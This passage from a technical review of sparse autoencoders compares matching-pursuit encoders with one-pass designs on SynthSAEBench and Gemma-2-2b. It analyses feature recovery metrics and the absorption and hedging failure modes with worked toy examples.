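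The method first trains an ordinary SAE and sorts its latents into eight groups by angular variance. Each group gets its own encoder matrix and its own limit on active latents, for example six in one group and one in another. The encoders start from the original SAE's weights. Fine-tuning then uses a single dictionary for all groups.

LocA-SAE keeps the speed of a one-pass encoder, but as the summary describes it, it has no explaining away. A standard encoder already has a separate row of weights for each latent, so dividing the rows among eight matrices does not by itself let the encoder compute anything new. LocA-SAE differs from a standard encoder in its limits within groups and its additional training. If it reduces absorption on Pythia more than ISTA refinement does, as the figures suggest, at least part of the improvement that Sun and colleagues attribute to less amortised inference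 can be achieved without any latent subtracting its contribution from another's score.

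## Do matching-pursuit encoders recover the true features?

Matching pursuit can reconstruct an activation fairly well even from arbitrary directions, so low reconstruction error does not show that it has found the true features. Suppose a dictionary holds 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, and the input is a vector unrelated to any of them. By a rough calculation, 25 steps of matching pursuit account for about a quarter of the input's squared length, and for more than half if there are only 256 dimensions.

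Tests on real activations cannot rule out a good fit built from the wrong latents, because nobody knows which features are present. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, reports that orthogonal matching pursuit reduced the reconstruction error of trained dictionaries by 15 to 25 per cent compared with their own encoders. The gain could come from finding the right latents or from combining the wrong ones more effectively.

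SAEBench, the standard suite of SAE tests for language models, therefore adds indirect measures of quality. One, sparse probing, checks whether a classifier can recognise a concept from a few latents. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, compared such measures with ground truth on 35 SAEs trained on synthetic data. For concepts that the SAEs had room to represent, the rank correlation between sparse probing and alignment with the true features was between about 0.5 and 0.9. Another test switches off latents to remove a spurious correlation from a classifier. With 500 latents switched off, the rank correlation was $-0.64$, so better SAEs tended to score worse.

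### Activations built from known features

SynthSAEBench, the benchmark that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also used for their supervised probes, avoids indirect measures by building each activation from its 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. The feature directions start out random, and a short optimisation then reduces the overlaps between them. The benchmark generates an activation in four steps:

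1. It draws a normally distributed number for each feature. Feature $i$ fires if its number exceeds $\Phi^{-1}(1 - p_i)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $p_i$ is the intended firing rate. The numbers share 25 random factors, so some features tend to fire together.
2. It gives each firing feature a strength, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean between 4 and 5. Negative strengths become zero.
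3. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features. These form 128 trees, in which each parent has four children and there are three levels below the root. A child can fire only if its parent does, and no two siblings can fire together. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's.
4. It multiplies each direction by its strength, adds up the results and adds a small constant offset.

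The firing rates follow a Zipfian distribution, so a few features are common and most are rare. The intended rates range from 0.4 to 0.0005, and an activation contains 34 features on average.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 4,096 latents on 200 million activations each, using five random seeds for every combination of encoder and sparsity level. Their MP-SAE runs the same number of steps on every input.

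### Measuring the dictionary and the firings

The benchmark's mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures the dictionary alone. For $L$ atoms $d_j$ and $N$ true feature directions $f_i$, all of length 1, an algorithm finds the one-to-one matching with the greatest total similarity. The MCC is the average over the matched pairs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)} |d_j^\top f_i|.$$

This MCC compares directions, unlike the one in the FISTA experiments of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, which compared activations. A perfect dictionary scores 1, but even a random one scores well above zero, because a random direction in 768 dimensions has a similarity of about 0.15 with the closest of the 16,384 features. An atom halfway between two orthogonal features has a similarity of 0.71 with each, so a dictionary can have a fairly high MCC even when many of its atoms mix features.

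The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for the feature whose direction is closest to its atom. Suppose a latent fires on 1,000 inputs, 600 of which contain its feature, and the feature is present on 800 inputs in total. The latent's precision is 0.6 and its recall is 0.75, so its F1 is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.6 \times 0.75}{0.6 + 0.75} = 0.67.$$

The benchmark averages this over all latents. F1 depends on the encoder as well as the dictionary, since a latent with a perfect atom still gets a low score if it fires on the wrong inputs.

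An SAE with 4,096 latents could in principle score 1 on both measures. Chanin built one by hand from the 4,096 most frequent true directions and their exact activations. However, it leaves out the other 12,288 features, so training only for low reconstruction error will not necessarily produce it.

### Better reconstruction, worse features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared MP-SAEs with ReLU, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at L0 values from 15 to 45. MP-SAEs explained the most variance but did poorly on the two quality measures, MCC and F1. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the activations poorly but had the best scores on both measures, with F1 peaking at about 0.88.

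The dictionaries differed moderately. Across Chanin's 35 SAEs, which cover the same five designs and sparsity levels, the MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. All were far better than chance, but none was close to perfect.

F1 fell steadily as L0 rose for the MP-SAEs, but also for the ReLU, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs. The drop is therefore a general problem of SAEs on this benchmark and only weak evidence about matching pursuit in particular. With more active latents, an SAE detects more of the features that are present but also fires more often on features that are absent. MCC stayed level or rose slightly over the same range.

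The overall ranking stayed the same when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the correlations between features, the firing rates and the spread of feature strengths, and when they tried a hierarchy six levels deep. MP-SAEs still led on reconstruction, and Matryoshka SAEs generally led on quality. The exception was data with very variable feature strengths, where the plain ReLU SAE had the highest MCC. A clear advantage of MP-SAEs was that they never had dead latents.

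The MP-SAEs that Chanin trained on Gemma-2-2b also reconstructed well but had poor latents. The synthetic data let researchers study the cause by changing one property of the features at a time.

### More overlap, better reconstruction

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed how much the features overlap by keeping all 16,384 features but varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. A feature's average similarity to its closest neighbour is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of dimensions, so it rises from about 0.11 in 1,536 dimensions to 0.26 in 256.

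All SAEs in this experiment had an L0 of 25. The training data grew with the number of dimensions, from about 100 million to 300 million activations, to allow for the larger number of weights.

As overlap grew, the one-pass SAEs explained less variance, as expected when features interfere more. The MP-SAEs explained more variance, but their MCC and F1 fell. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that MP-SAEs overfit the noise from superposition, using accidental overlaps between atoms to improve reconstruction without learning the features.

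This explanation is plausible given how the algorithm works. After the encoder subtracts the strongest features for which it has latents, the residual contains weak features, features that have no latent of their own, and errors from the earlier coefficients. Their sum may not point along any one feature, but the encoder has 4,096 atoms to choose from, so some atom will overlap with it by chance.

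For a residual unrelated to the dictionary, the expected size of the best overlap depends on the number of dimensions. Subtracting that atom's contribution removes a share of the squared residual equal to the square of the overlap:

| Dimensions | Best overlap among 4,096 random atoms | Share removed in one step |
|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 0.09 | 0.8% |
| 768 | 0.13 | 1.7% |
| 256 | 0.22 | 5% |

The encoder selects this atom even if its feature is absent, then looks for an atom that fits what remains. Selecting an atom whose feature is absent always lowers the error, but it is also a false firing, which lowers the latent's precision and F1. The error falls about six times as much per step in 256 dimensions as in 1,536.

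The same selections could damage the dictionary. This MP-SAE is trained only to minimize reconstruction error, so training turns each selected atom slightly towards the residual it was chosen to fit. If a latent often fires on leftovers, its atom drifts away from the feature it would otherwise represent, and the MCC falls.

A one-pass encoder has fewer opportunities to do this. It scores its atoms against the whole activation, and the leftovers are only a small part of that. It also cannot lower one latent's coefficient to make room for another, so a false firing often makes the reconstruction worse, as it did for the input $2d_3$. The training loss then penalizes the false firing.

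"Overfitting" usually describes a model that fits its training examples but does badly on new ones. SynthSAEBench can generate unlimited new activations, and the MP-SAEs reconstruct those well. The MP-SAEs instead overfit to low reconstruction error, which is the wrong target, so more training data would not necessarily help.

The experiment shows that this encoder's reconstruction improved while its recovery of the true features got worse. It does not directly show that the extra variance explained came from atoms fitted to the residual. Counting false firings at each step would test that more directly. Running matching pursuit on the true dictionary would show how many of the false firings come from the search itself and how many from badly learned atoms.

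### A rerun with a different ranking

Vafaii and colleagues later repeated the experiment on overlap with three seeds and published exact values. They used the same numbers of features and latents but did not scale a child's strength by its parent's. The table gives the average MCC for each encoder:

| Dimensions | Matching pursuit | ReLU | JumpReLU | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
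| 1,536 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| 1,024 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 768 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 512 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 384 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 256 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

In the standard setting of 768 dimensions, the ranking resembles the original one. Matryoshka ranks first, and matching pursuit ranks behind every one-pass encoder except ReLU. But the gap between Matryoshka and matching pursuit is only 0.05.

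At the highest overlap, matching pursuit has by far the best dictionary of the five. Its MCC falls by only 0.02 from 1,536 to 256 dimensions, while the MCCs of JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka fall by 0.15 to 0.18. This is expected if explaining away protects an encoder from interference.

Dead latents account for part of the difference. In 256 dimensions, about 1,200 of JumpReLU's 4,096 latents were dead. If their atoms matched the true features only at the chance level for that dimension, about 0.25, the remaining atoms would average about 0.69, close to matching pursuit's score. BatchTopK and Matryoshka had only about 160 dead latents each, far too few to explain their low scores.

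The two experiments may be compatible. Matching pursuit's MCC fell at high overlap in both, but the size of the fall is hard to compare because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso published their results as curves without a table. The rerun does weaken one part of their argument. MCC fell much further for most of the simpler encoders, so a falling MCC is not by itself evidence that an expressive encoder is overfitting.

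The main evidence for overfitting is then F1 and the rise in variance explained, and Vafaii and colleagues report neither for their version of this experiment. An MP-SAE could keep fairly accurate atoms at high overlap and still activate them on the wrong inputs, as matching pursuit did on $d_1 + d_2$ even with a perfect dictionary.

### Does the SAE have too few latents?

With 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, the SAE has to leave most features out or mix them into other latents, which leaves a greedy encoder a large residual to fit. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso defend using so few latents because they expect the same shortage of latents in language models, and they want to find SAEs that recover features cleanly despite it. Still, a poor score here could be due more to the shortage than to the encoder.

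Vafaii and colleagues also trained SAEs with 16,384 latents, one for each feature, in 768 dimensions. They first trained the one-pass SAEs with ordinary settings. Many of those latents died, so they retrained three of the designs with a different sparsity target, a lower learning rate towards the end of training, and measures to keep latents alive. These improved runs used a single seed.

| Encoder | MCC | F1 | MCC, improved training | F1, improved training |
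|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | 0.81 | 0.78 | – | – |
| ReLU | 0.65 | 0.64 | – | – |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

This F1 is an average over the true features after a one-to-one matching, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.88 for the smaller SAEs.

With ordinary training, matching pursuit recovered the features much better than any one-pass encoder in the table. Much of its lead came from having so few dead latents, two on average, compared with about 1,700 for BatchTopK, 5,200 for Matryoshka and 8,100 for JumpReLU. With improved training, JumpReLU and Matryoshka overtook it on both MCC and F1, while BatchTopK matched its MCC but not its F1.

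Matching pursuit did particularly well on rare features. On the least frequent quarter of features, its F1 was 0.82, compared with 0.73 for the improved JumpReLU SAE and 0.85 for the improved Matryoshka SAE. The comparison used an MP-SAE without similar improvements, so its best possible score may be higher.

How well matching pursuit compares on this benchmark therefore depends heavily on dictionary size and on how well the competing SAEs were trained. It performs poorly with 4,096 latents, but that result does not hold for an SAE with enough latents for every feature.

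### What the benchmark leaves out

Every feature in SynthSAEBench is a single linear direction, so the benchmark cannot test whether MP-SAE finds features that no linear map can extract. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard the benchmark as a minimum requirement, arguing that an SAE that fails when its assumptions hold by construction is unlikely to work on a real language model. This argument is convincing for designs that assume linear features, but less so for MP-SAE, which could do worse on simple linear features and still find others that one-pass encoders miss.

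The hierarchy in SynthSAEBench also lacks the kind of overlap MP-SAE was designed to handle. Siblings exclude each other, like "bird" and "fish" in the example of conditional orthogonality, but their directions are random and overlap no more than those of unrelated features. Matching pursuit therefore has little confusion between siblings to resolve. Many trees can also be active at once, so an input can contain several features from the same level, whereas the guarantee of exact recovery requires at most one active feature per level.

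The fixed number of steps may also put the MP-SAE at a disadvantage. On an input with few features, it has to use the remaining steps to fit the residual, whereas BatchTopK and JumpReLU can activate fewer latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso left out early stopping because it complicates training and had not improved results in Chanin's earlier tests.

However, surplus steps are unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the experiment on overlap, the encoder took 25 steps on inputs that contained 34 features on average, so it could have spent most of its steps on features that were present if it had latents for them. The larger SAEs in the rerun had a target of 35 active latents but averaged about 30, which suggests that some steps went to latents that were already active.

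Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that expressive encoders overfit easily, but they tested only matching pursuit, which differs from other expressive encoders in several ways. It selects latents greedily, uses the same atoms for scoring and reconstruction, and must activate latents even when nothing worth explaining remains. An ISTA encoder penalizes every unit of activation and can leave a small residual unexplained. BeFOND, the iterative method that Vafaii and colleagues propose, recovered the features better than any one-pass SAE they tested on the same benchmark, so the failure of MP-SAEs is not common to all iterative encoders.

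## Does competition between latents reduce absorption?

Competition between latents can either prevent or cause absorption, depending on which atoms the dictionary contains and how many steps the encoder can take. MP-SAEs avoided absorption in a small synthetic test, but on a language model they scored worse on absorption than one-pass SAEs.

### The word "short"

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the problem in *A is for Absorption*, where they tested whether SAE latents track the first letter of a word. First letters make a convenient test because the right answer is known for every token. A linear probe can also read the letter from the activations, so the information is available to an SAE.

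One Gemma Scope SAE at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2b has a latent, number 6510, that seems to represent "starts with S". It detects such words with an F1 of 0.81, but it doesn't fire on "short". Latent 1085, which responds only to variants of "short", fires instead.

The team then tested whether latent 1085 had taken over the information about the letter. They switched off latents one at a time on "short" and measured how much the language model's preference for the correct letter fell. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect, but the effect disappeared when they removed the part of its atom along the probe's direction before switching the latent off. That part is small: the atom's cosine similarity with the probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

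Here "starts with S" is the parent feature and "short" is the child, because the child never occurs without the parent. Chanin and colleagues distinguish absorption from feature splitting, in which several latents divide a concept in a way people can recognise. In another Gemma Scope SAE, for example, one latent fires on words that begin with a lowercase "l" and another on words that begin with a capital "L". A person can find both and use them together. With absorption, the latent fails to fire on some inputs that nobody would guess from the inputs on which it does fire.

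Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the number of latents or the sparsity did not eliminate it. Absorption matters most when someone uses a latent to monitor for something such as deceptive behaviour, because the latent may fail to fire on some cases while looking reliable on the rest.

### Why sparsity rewards a merged atom

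Let $p$ and $c$ be orthogonal vectors of length 1 that stand for a parent and a child feature. Ignoring all other features, the SAE sees two kinds of input, $p$ and $p + c$. A dictionary with the atoms $p$ and $c$ reconstructs both exactly. So does a dictionary with $p$ and a merged atom,

$$m = \frac{p + c}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

On the input $p + c$, the first dictionary needs two active latents with a total activation of 2, while the second needs only one, with an activation of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The merged atom therefore lowers the penalty whether training penalises the number of active latents or their total activation, and a TopK encoder can use the saved latent for something else.

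Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them. They then made feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did, without changing how often either fired. The atom of the latent for feature 1 now mixed the two features, and the latent for feature 0 did not fire when feature 1 was present. In one sample with both features at strength 1, the latent for feature 1 fired at 1.42, almost exactly the calculated $\sqrt{2}$.

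The same researchers later varied the parent's strength slightly, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A merged atom adds parent and child in a fixed proportion, so it could no longer match every input exactly. The parent latent made up part of the difference. It fired at 0.20 when both features had a strength of 1, but did not fire when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. This is partial absorption, and such a latent is hardly more useful as a detector than one that never fires. In another experiment, the child occurred without the parent 5 per cent of the time. A mild sparsity penalty then only weakened the parent latent, but a penalty four times as large stopped it from firing.

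Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out the costs for families with several children. In their model a parent has direction $v$, each child is $v + \alpha r_i$, and the directions $v$ and $r_i$ are all orthogonal and of length 1. The input is the sum of $k$ active children. One atom per child reconstructs it exactly at a cost of $\lambda k$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty for each active latent. The parent atom alone costs only $\lambda$ but leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. It is the cheaper choice when

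$$\lambda \geq \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

Zhang and colleagues call this outcome absorption, but here the children disappear into the parent, which is nearly the reverse of what happened to "short". Their child atoms already contain the parent's direction, so they are merged atoms like $m$. When only one child is active, the threshold is infinite, so the merged atom beats the parent atom at any penalty. In this model, the interpretable dictionary, with separate atoms for $v$ and each $r_i$, would also reconstruct the input exactly, but it would always need one more active latent than the merged atoms do.

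### Subtracting the parent

An encoder that works on the residual might avoid this. If it selects the parent first on the input $p + c$ and subtracts it, only $c$ remains. The next atom then has to fit only the child, and mixing the parent into it would not improve the reconstruction. *From Flat to Hierarchical* uses this kind of reasoning to present MP-SAE as suited to hierarchies.

The argument depends on the encoder selecting the parent first. As an illustration, the table follows matching pursuit with each of the two dictionaries:

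| Atoms | Input | First selection | Second selection | Parent latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $c$ | $p$ | $p$ at 1 | none needed | 1 |
| $p$ and $c$ | $p + c$ | $p$ at 1 | $c$ at 1 | 1 |
| $p$ and $m$ | $p$ | $p$ at 1 | none needed | 1 |
| $p$ and $m$ | $p + c$ | $m$ at 1.41 | none needed | 0 |

In the last row, the parent latent initially scores 1 and the merged latent scores 1.41. The encoder selects the merged latent, which leaves no residual, so the parent's score drops to zero. Explaining away is working as intended here, because the merged latent accounts for both the parent and the child. Adding $c$ to the dictionary as a third atom would not change the result, because $m$ would still have the highest score.

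Greedy selection generally favors merged atoms. Among vectors of length 1, the one pointing along an input has the largest inner product with it. If a parent and a child always occur in the same proportion, greedy selection will therefore choose an atom along their sum over either one at the first step. The L1 penalty in ISTA also favors the merged atom because it lowers the total activation. For example, if the parent and child directions are orthogonal and each has an activation of 1, the merged atom needs an activation of only 1.41, compared with a total of 2 for separate atoms.

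The merged atom $m$ contains equal parts of $p$ and $c$, so it scores lower than $p$ when the parent is more than about 2.4 times as strong as the child. The encoder then selects the parent first. The merged atom fits the remaining child badly, and training turns it towards $c$. The case for iterative encoders is therefore strongest when parents are much stronger than their children. First letters are probably weaker than their children, judging by latent 1085, whose atom has only a small component along the letter's direction.

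### A limited number of steps

The table shows what the encoder does with a merged atom but not why training would produce one. With two steps and no other features, both dictionaries reconstruct both inputs exactly, so reconstruction error favors neither.

That changes when the input contains more features than the encoder has steps. For example, an encoder might take two steps on $p + c + d$, where $d$ is a third orthogonal feature of length 1. With the atoms $p$, $c$ and $d$, it leaves out one feature, so the squared error is 1. With $p$, $m$ and $d$, it selects $m$ and then $d$ and reconstructs the input exactly. The merged dictionary does no worse on other inputs, because the child never occurs alone. A fixed number of steps therefore favors absorption just as a sparsity penalty does, even though the training loss contains no such penalty.

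Stopping at a target error can have a similar effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a child has strength 8, its parent has strength 1, and the encoder stops once the residual is shorter than 2. The encoder selects the child, subtracts it, and stops with the parent still in the residual. Since this happens every time the child occurs, training tilts the child's atom towards the parent until it points along $8c + p$. Its cosine similarity with the parent is then 0.12, the same as that of the "short" latent with its probe. Subtracting the child's atom now removes the parent too, so the parent latent would have a score of zero even if the encoder continued.

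### Tied weights

The researchers who named absorption found that tying the encoder weights to the decoder's removed it from their toy SAEs. The two-feature example shows why. A tied parent latent scores 1 on both $p$ and $p + c$, because $c$ is orthogonal to $p$, so no threshold can turn it off on only one of these inputs. With the merged atom in the dictionary, both latents would fire on $p + c$ and the reconstruction would be $2p + c$, which counts the parent twice.

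An SAE with separate encoder weights can keep $p$ as the parent's atom but read the input along $p - c$, which gives 1 on $p$ and 0 on $p + c$. Absorption in one-pass SAEs depends on this difference between a latent's encoder and decoder directions. Tying the weights prevented absorption even when the team packed ten features into nine dimensions, although the reconstruction was no longer perfect. The team had not tried tied weights on a language model.

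An MP-SAE also has tied weights, so one might expect the same protection. But tying fixes only how the latents read the residual, and the residual changes. After the encoder selects $m$, the parent's score is

$$p^\top\big(x - (m^\top x)\,m\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}(p - c)^\top x.$$

The parent latent now responds to the input along $p - c$, the same direction that an untied encoder has to learn. The subtraction thus restores the asymmetry that tying removed, and only on inputs where the encoder selects the merged latent, so the parent latent still fires normally on all other inputs.

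### A tree of 20 concepts

The best evidence for MP-SAE comes from a test on a synthetic concept tree, which *From Flat to Hierarchical* adapts from the work on Matryoshka SAEs. The tree has 11 parents, three of which have three children each, and the 20 concepts are unit vectors in 20 dimensions. Exactly one parent is active on every input, and each of the three parents with children is active 20 per cent of the time. When one of these three is active, each of its children has a 20 per cent chance of being active, but two siblings are never active together. An input therefore contains 1.36 concepts on average. The strength of each active concept is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.25.

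The team could also vary how much concepts with the same parent overlapped, while keeping parents and children orthogonal. It trained ReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs at several levels of overlap and measured two errors in their dictionaries. The Flat MSE measures how far the overlaps between atoms on the same level differ from the true overlaps. The Hierarchical MSE measures the overlaps between atoms on different levels, which should be zero. Absorption raises the Hierarchical MSE because the merged atom $m$ has an overlap of 0.71 with its parent. Both errors are medians over ten runs.

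Without overlap between siblings, the ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. Their child atoms partly aligned with the parents, and the parent latents fired too weakly when a child was active. MP-SAE recovered the true dictionary and activated the right latents at the right strengths. It did equally well with an overlap of 0.3. At 0.6, it recovered only part of the overlap within levels but still separated the levels better than the other SAEs. At 0.9, every SAE did badly, and MP-SAE preserved the hierarchy better than the similarities between siblings.

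The Matryoshka SAE had low Hierarchical MSE but lost the structure within levels, often giving siblings negative overlaps that the true concepts did not have. According to the main text, it avoids absorption, but according to the appendix, it does so only some of the time, and it failed in two of the four runs shown at zero overlap. The ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs had reasonable overlaps within levels but showed confusion between levels.

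These results show that an MP-SAE can learn a hierarchy without absorption, but not that competition is the reason. MP-SAE was the only design in the comparison with tied weights. At zero overlap, the 20 concepts are all orthogonal, and in that setting tying alone removed absorption from a one-pass SAE, so a tied one-pass encoder might have done just as well. At an overlap of 0.3, there is some interference that updating the residual can reduce, so competition may have helped more there.

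Training also put much less pressure on MP-SAE to absorb. The team trained the other SAEs to use 1.36 active latents on average, the true number, but set no such target for MP-SAE, which could take as many steps as it needed. Extra steps carried no penalty, so merging two atoms into one had no benefit.

Merging a parent with its child does worsen reconstruction here, because parents and children varied in strength independently. If the parent has strength 1.2 and the child 1.8, the merged latent fires at 2.12 and leaves a residual of length 0.42. The parent latent cannot reduce this residual because its score is now $-0.3$. Separate parent and child atoms reconstruct the same input exactly in two steps. An MP-SAE trained only to reconstruct this tree should therefore learn the true concepts if it has enough steps. In a language model, though, an activation probably contains far more features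 than the encoder has steps to describe.

### The test on Gemma-2-2b

Chanin trained MP-SAEs on a language model in December 2025, partly to see whether they reduced absorption there. He used activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b on 300 million tokens of text from The Pile. Each SAE had about 32,000 latents. Two MP-SAEs stopped at a residual threshold and used about 85 and 265 latents per token, while a third always took 85 steps. For comparison, he trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on the same data at both sparsity levels.

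The MP-SAEs explained more variance than the other SAEs at the same L0, and the Matryoshka SAEs explained the least. The MP-SAE with a fixed number of steps did slightly better than the one that stopped early.

Chanin measured the quality of the latents with k-sparse probing, which trains a linear classifier to detect a labelled concept, such as the sentiment of a review, using only the $k$ latents that best indicate it. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) chooses these latents by comparing their average activations on positive and negative examples. If one latent matches the concept, the classifier does well even with $k = 1$. Chanin used more than a hundred such tasks, with $k = 1$ and $k = 16$. Every MP-SAE scored noticeably lower than the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at both settings.

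He then ran SAEBench's absorption test, which builds on the first-letter experiments. The test trains a linear probe for each letter and uses k-sparse probing to find the letter's main latents. It then looks for words on which those latents fail to represent the letter while other latents supply the missing part of the probe's direction. *AdaptiveK* (2025) describes two summary measures, the share of words with full absorption and an average absorption fraction. Chanin and colleagues explain in their work on hedging that the fraction also captures partial absorption.

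The MP-SAEs had much higher absorption rates than the BatchTopK SAEs, and the Matryoshka SAEs had the lowest. The three designs rank in the same order for variance explained. Chanin interprets absorption as a way to reconstruct more with a given number of latents, which a more flexible encoder is better at exploiting. This agrees with the worked case, in which the merged dictionary had the lower error when steps were limited. Three designs are too few to establish the connection, though, and matching pursuit would probably have reconstructed the activations well even without absorption.

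The same defect may partly explain the poor probing scores. When a classifier uses a single latent, its threshold can be set to exclude weak false firings, but it cannot recover missing ones. If a concept's latent does not fire on words whose own latents have absorbed the concept, the classifier will miss those words.

Chanin warned that his analysis was not rigorous. He trained only a few MP-SAEs, all at one layer of one model, and the absorption test covers only first letters. He also said the absorption metric might be invalid for MP-SAEs, although he could not think of a reason why it would be.

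The metric may overstate absorption in MP-SAEs. *From Flat to Hierarchical* found that MP-SAEs learn more coherent dictionaries than one-pass SAEs, meaning that their atoms overlap more, so more of them may happen to have a component along a letter's probe direction. The metric could then count a letter as absorbed when many latents each carry a little of it, even if no single child latent has taken it over. The metric also depends on finding the right main latents, which may be harder in MP-SAEs because the probing results suggest that their single latents match concepts less well. In both cases, however, the latent that seems to stand for the letter would still miss words that begin with it, so a better metric might change the diagnosis without making MP-SAEs more useful.

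### How far can the benchmarks be trusted?

Chanin's May 2026 audit of SAEBench leaves out the absorption metric because it measures one particular failure, not general quality. The audit therefore cannot show whether the metric suits MP-SAEs. Seven of the 35 SAEs in its synthetic test were MP-SAEs, but its tests on real language models included none.

The audit gives more support to the probing result. The probing tasks Chanin had used on Gemma were the most reliable of the measures he examined. He ran them five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE with different random seeds, and the standard deviation of the accuracy at $k = 1$ was 0.001. He calculated that a difference of only 0.004 between two SAEs would exceed the evaluation's noise. The probing tasks also separated BatchTopK from Matryoshka SAEs more clearly than any other measure except those of reconstruction.

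That precision applies to repeated evaluations of one SAE, and retraining the same design can change the result by more. When four similar Matryoshka SAEs were each trained with three seeds, a different one did best at $k = 16$ for each seed. Chance is a less likely explanation for the gap between MP-SAEs and the rest on Gemma, because it appeared at both values of $k$ and for all three MP-SAEs, but nobody has repeated that comparison with several seeds.

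Probing also can't show whether an SAE's atoms are right, only whether its code separates concepts. When Chanin shuffled the atoms of a trained SAE so that every latent wrote the wrong direction, probing accuracy stayed at 0.881. An SAE with random weights and the same L0 still reached 0.745. This limitation matters less for absorption, because whether the parent latent fires is a property of the code. Probing also failed to distinguish good SAEs from better ones on the synthetic data. With 16 latents, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every SAE, even though their dictionaries differed considerably in quality.

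Chanin had also tried to evaluate the Gemma MP-SAEs with SAEBench's two tests that switch off latents, but the tests were too slow with a matching-pursuit encoder. The missing results matter less because the audit found both tests unreliable. At some settings, their scores fell as an SAE received more training.

Chanin ran both the comparison and the audit, so the audit is not an independent check on his results. A direct test would use synthetic data with known parent and child features, such as SynthSAEBench, and count how often a parent latent fails to activate when a child feature is present. It would avoid inferring the main latents from probes, and it could distinguish absorption from cases where a letter's direction is spread over many atoms.

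### Nested training for a matching-pursuit encoder

Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption without explaining away. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues compared more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, none based on matching pursuit, and Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes the effect in a toy hierarchy, where a standard SAE's parent latent stopped firing when a child was active but the Matryoshka SAE's did not.

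The two-feature example shows why. The parent's atom goes in a first group that must reconstruct the input by itself, and the child's atom goes in a second group that joins the first for the full reconstruction. On $p + c$, the merged dictionary leaves the parent latent inactive, so the first group reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. With separate atoms, the first group reconstructs $p$ and has an error of 1. Both dictionaries give a perfect full reconstruction, so the separate atoms now have the lower total error. Zhang and colleagues reach a related conclusion for their model. If nested training fixes an atom to the parent, the only remaining question is whether each child's own contribution justifies using a latent.

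Chanin suggested combining the two ideas in a Matryoshka MP-SAE but did not build one, and in his later benchmarks he still treats Matryoshka and matching pursuit as separate designs. The calculation above would also apply to an MP-SAE that took two steps. If the parent and child had separate atoms and the encoder took only one step, it would have to leave one of them out. Even if it selected the parent, the total error would be 2, the same as for the merged dictionary, so separate atoms would no longer have an advantage. A nested objective might therefore need a generous number of steps to work with matching pursuit.

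Another option would be to make the encoder search the first group of atoms before it can select from the second. It would then have to subtract the parent before any merged atom could compete, which is the order assumed in the original argument for MP-SAE.

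## Does competition between latents reduce hedging?

Absorption can occur only if the dictionary has latents for both the parent and the child. If it has room for just one, hedging can occur instead, where the atom of one feature picks up part of a correlated feature that has no latent. Competition cannot remove this mixture, because there is no latent to account for the missing feature. Competition might help with a related problem, in which every feature has a latent but too few latents are allowed to fire at once.

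### A feature without a latent

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with a single latent on two orthogonal features of strength 1. In one experiment, feature 1 was present on a quarter of the inputs, and feature 2 was present on a fifth of those inputs and on no others. Ideally, the latent would represent only feature 1, but its atom's cosine similarity with feature 2 was about a quarter of its similarity with feature 1. Its encoder row contained roughly the same mixture.

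The squared-error loss causes this mixing. An atom that points exactly along feature 1 reconstructs the input perfectly when feature 1 is alone, but misses feature 2 completely when both are present. Squaring penalizes one large error more than several small ones, so adding a little of feature 2 to the atom lowers the average loss. A stronger L1 penalty did not prevent the mixing. Feature 2 never occurs alone, so including it does not make the latent fire more often.

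Hedging can occur without a hierarchy. When feature 2 was present on 20 per cent of inputs with feature 1 and 10 per cent of those without it, the atom mixed the two features under a weak L1 penalty but not under a strong one. When Chanin and colleagues swapped these rates, the atom picked up a negative component of feature 2, which a stronger penalty did not remove. In both cases, an SAE with two latents recovered both features perfectly.

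| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Squared reconstruction error |
| Which features have latents | Both | Only one |
| Effect on encoder and decoder | Different | Roughly the same |
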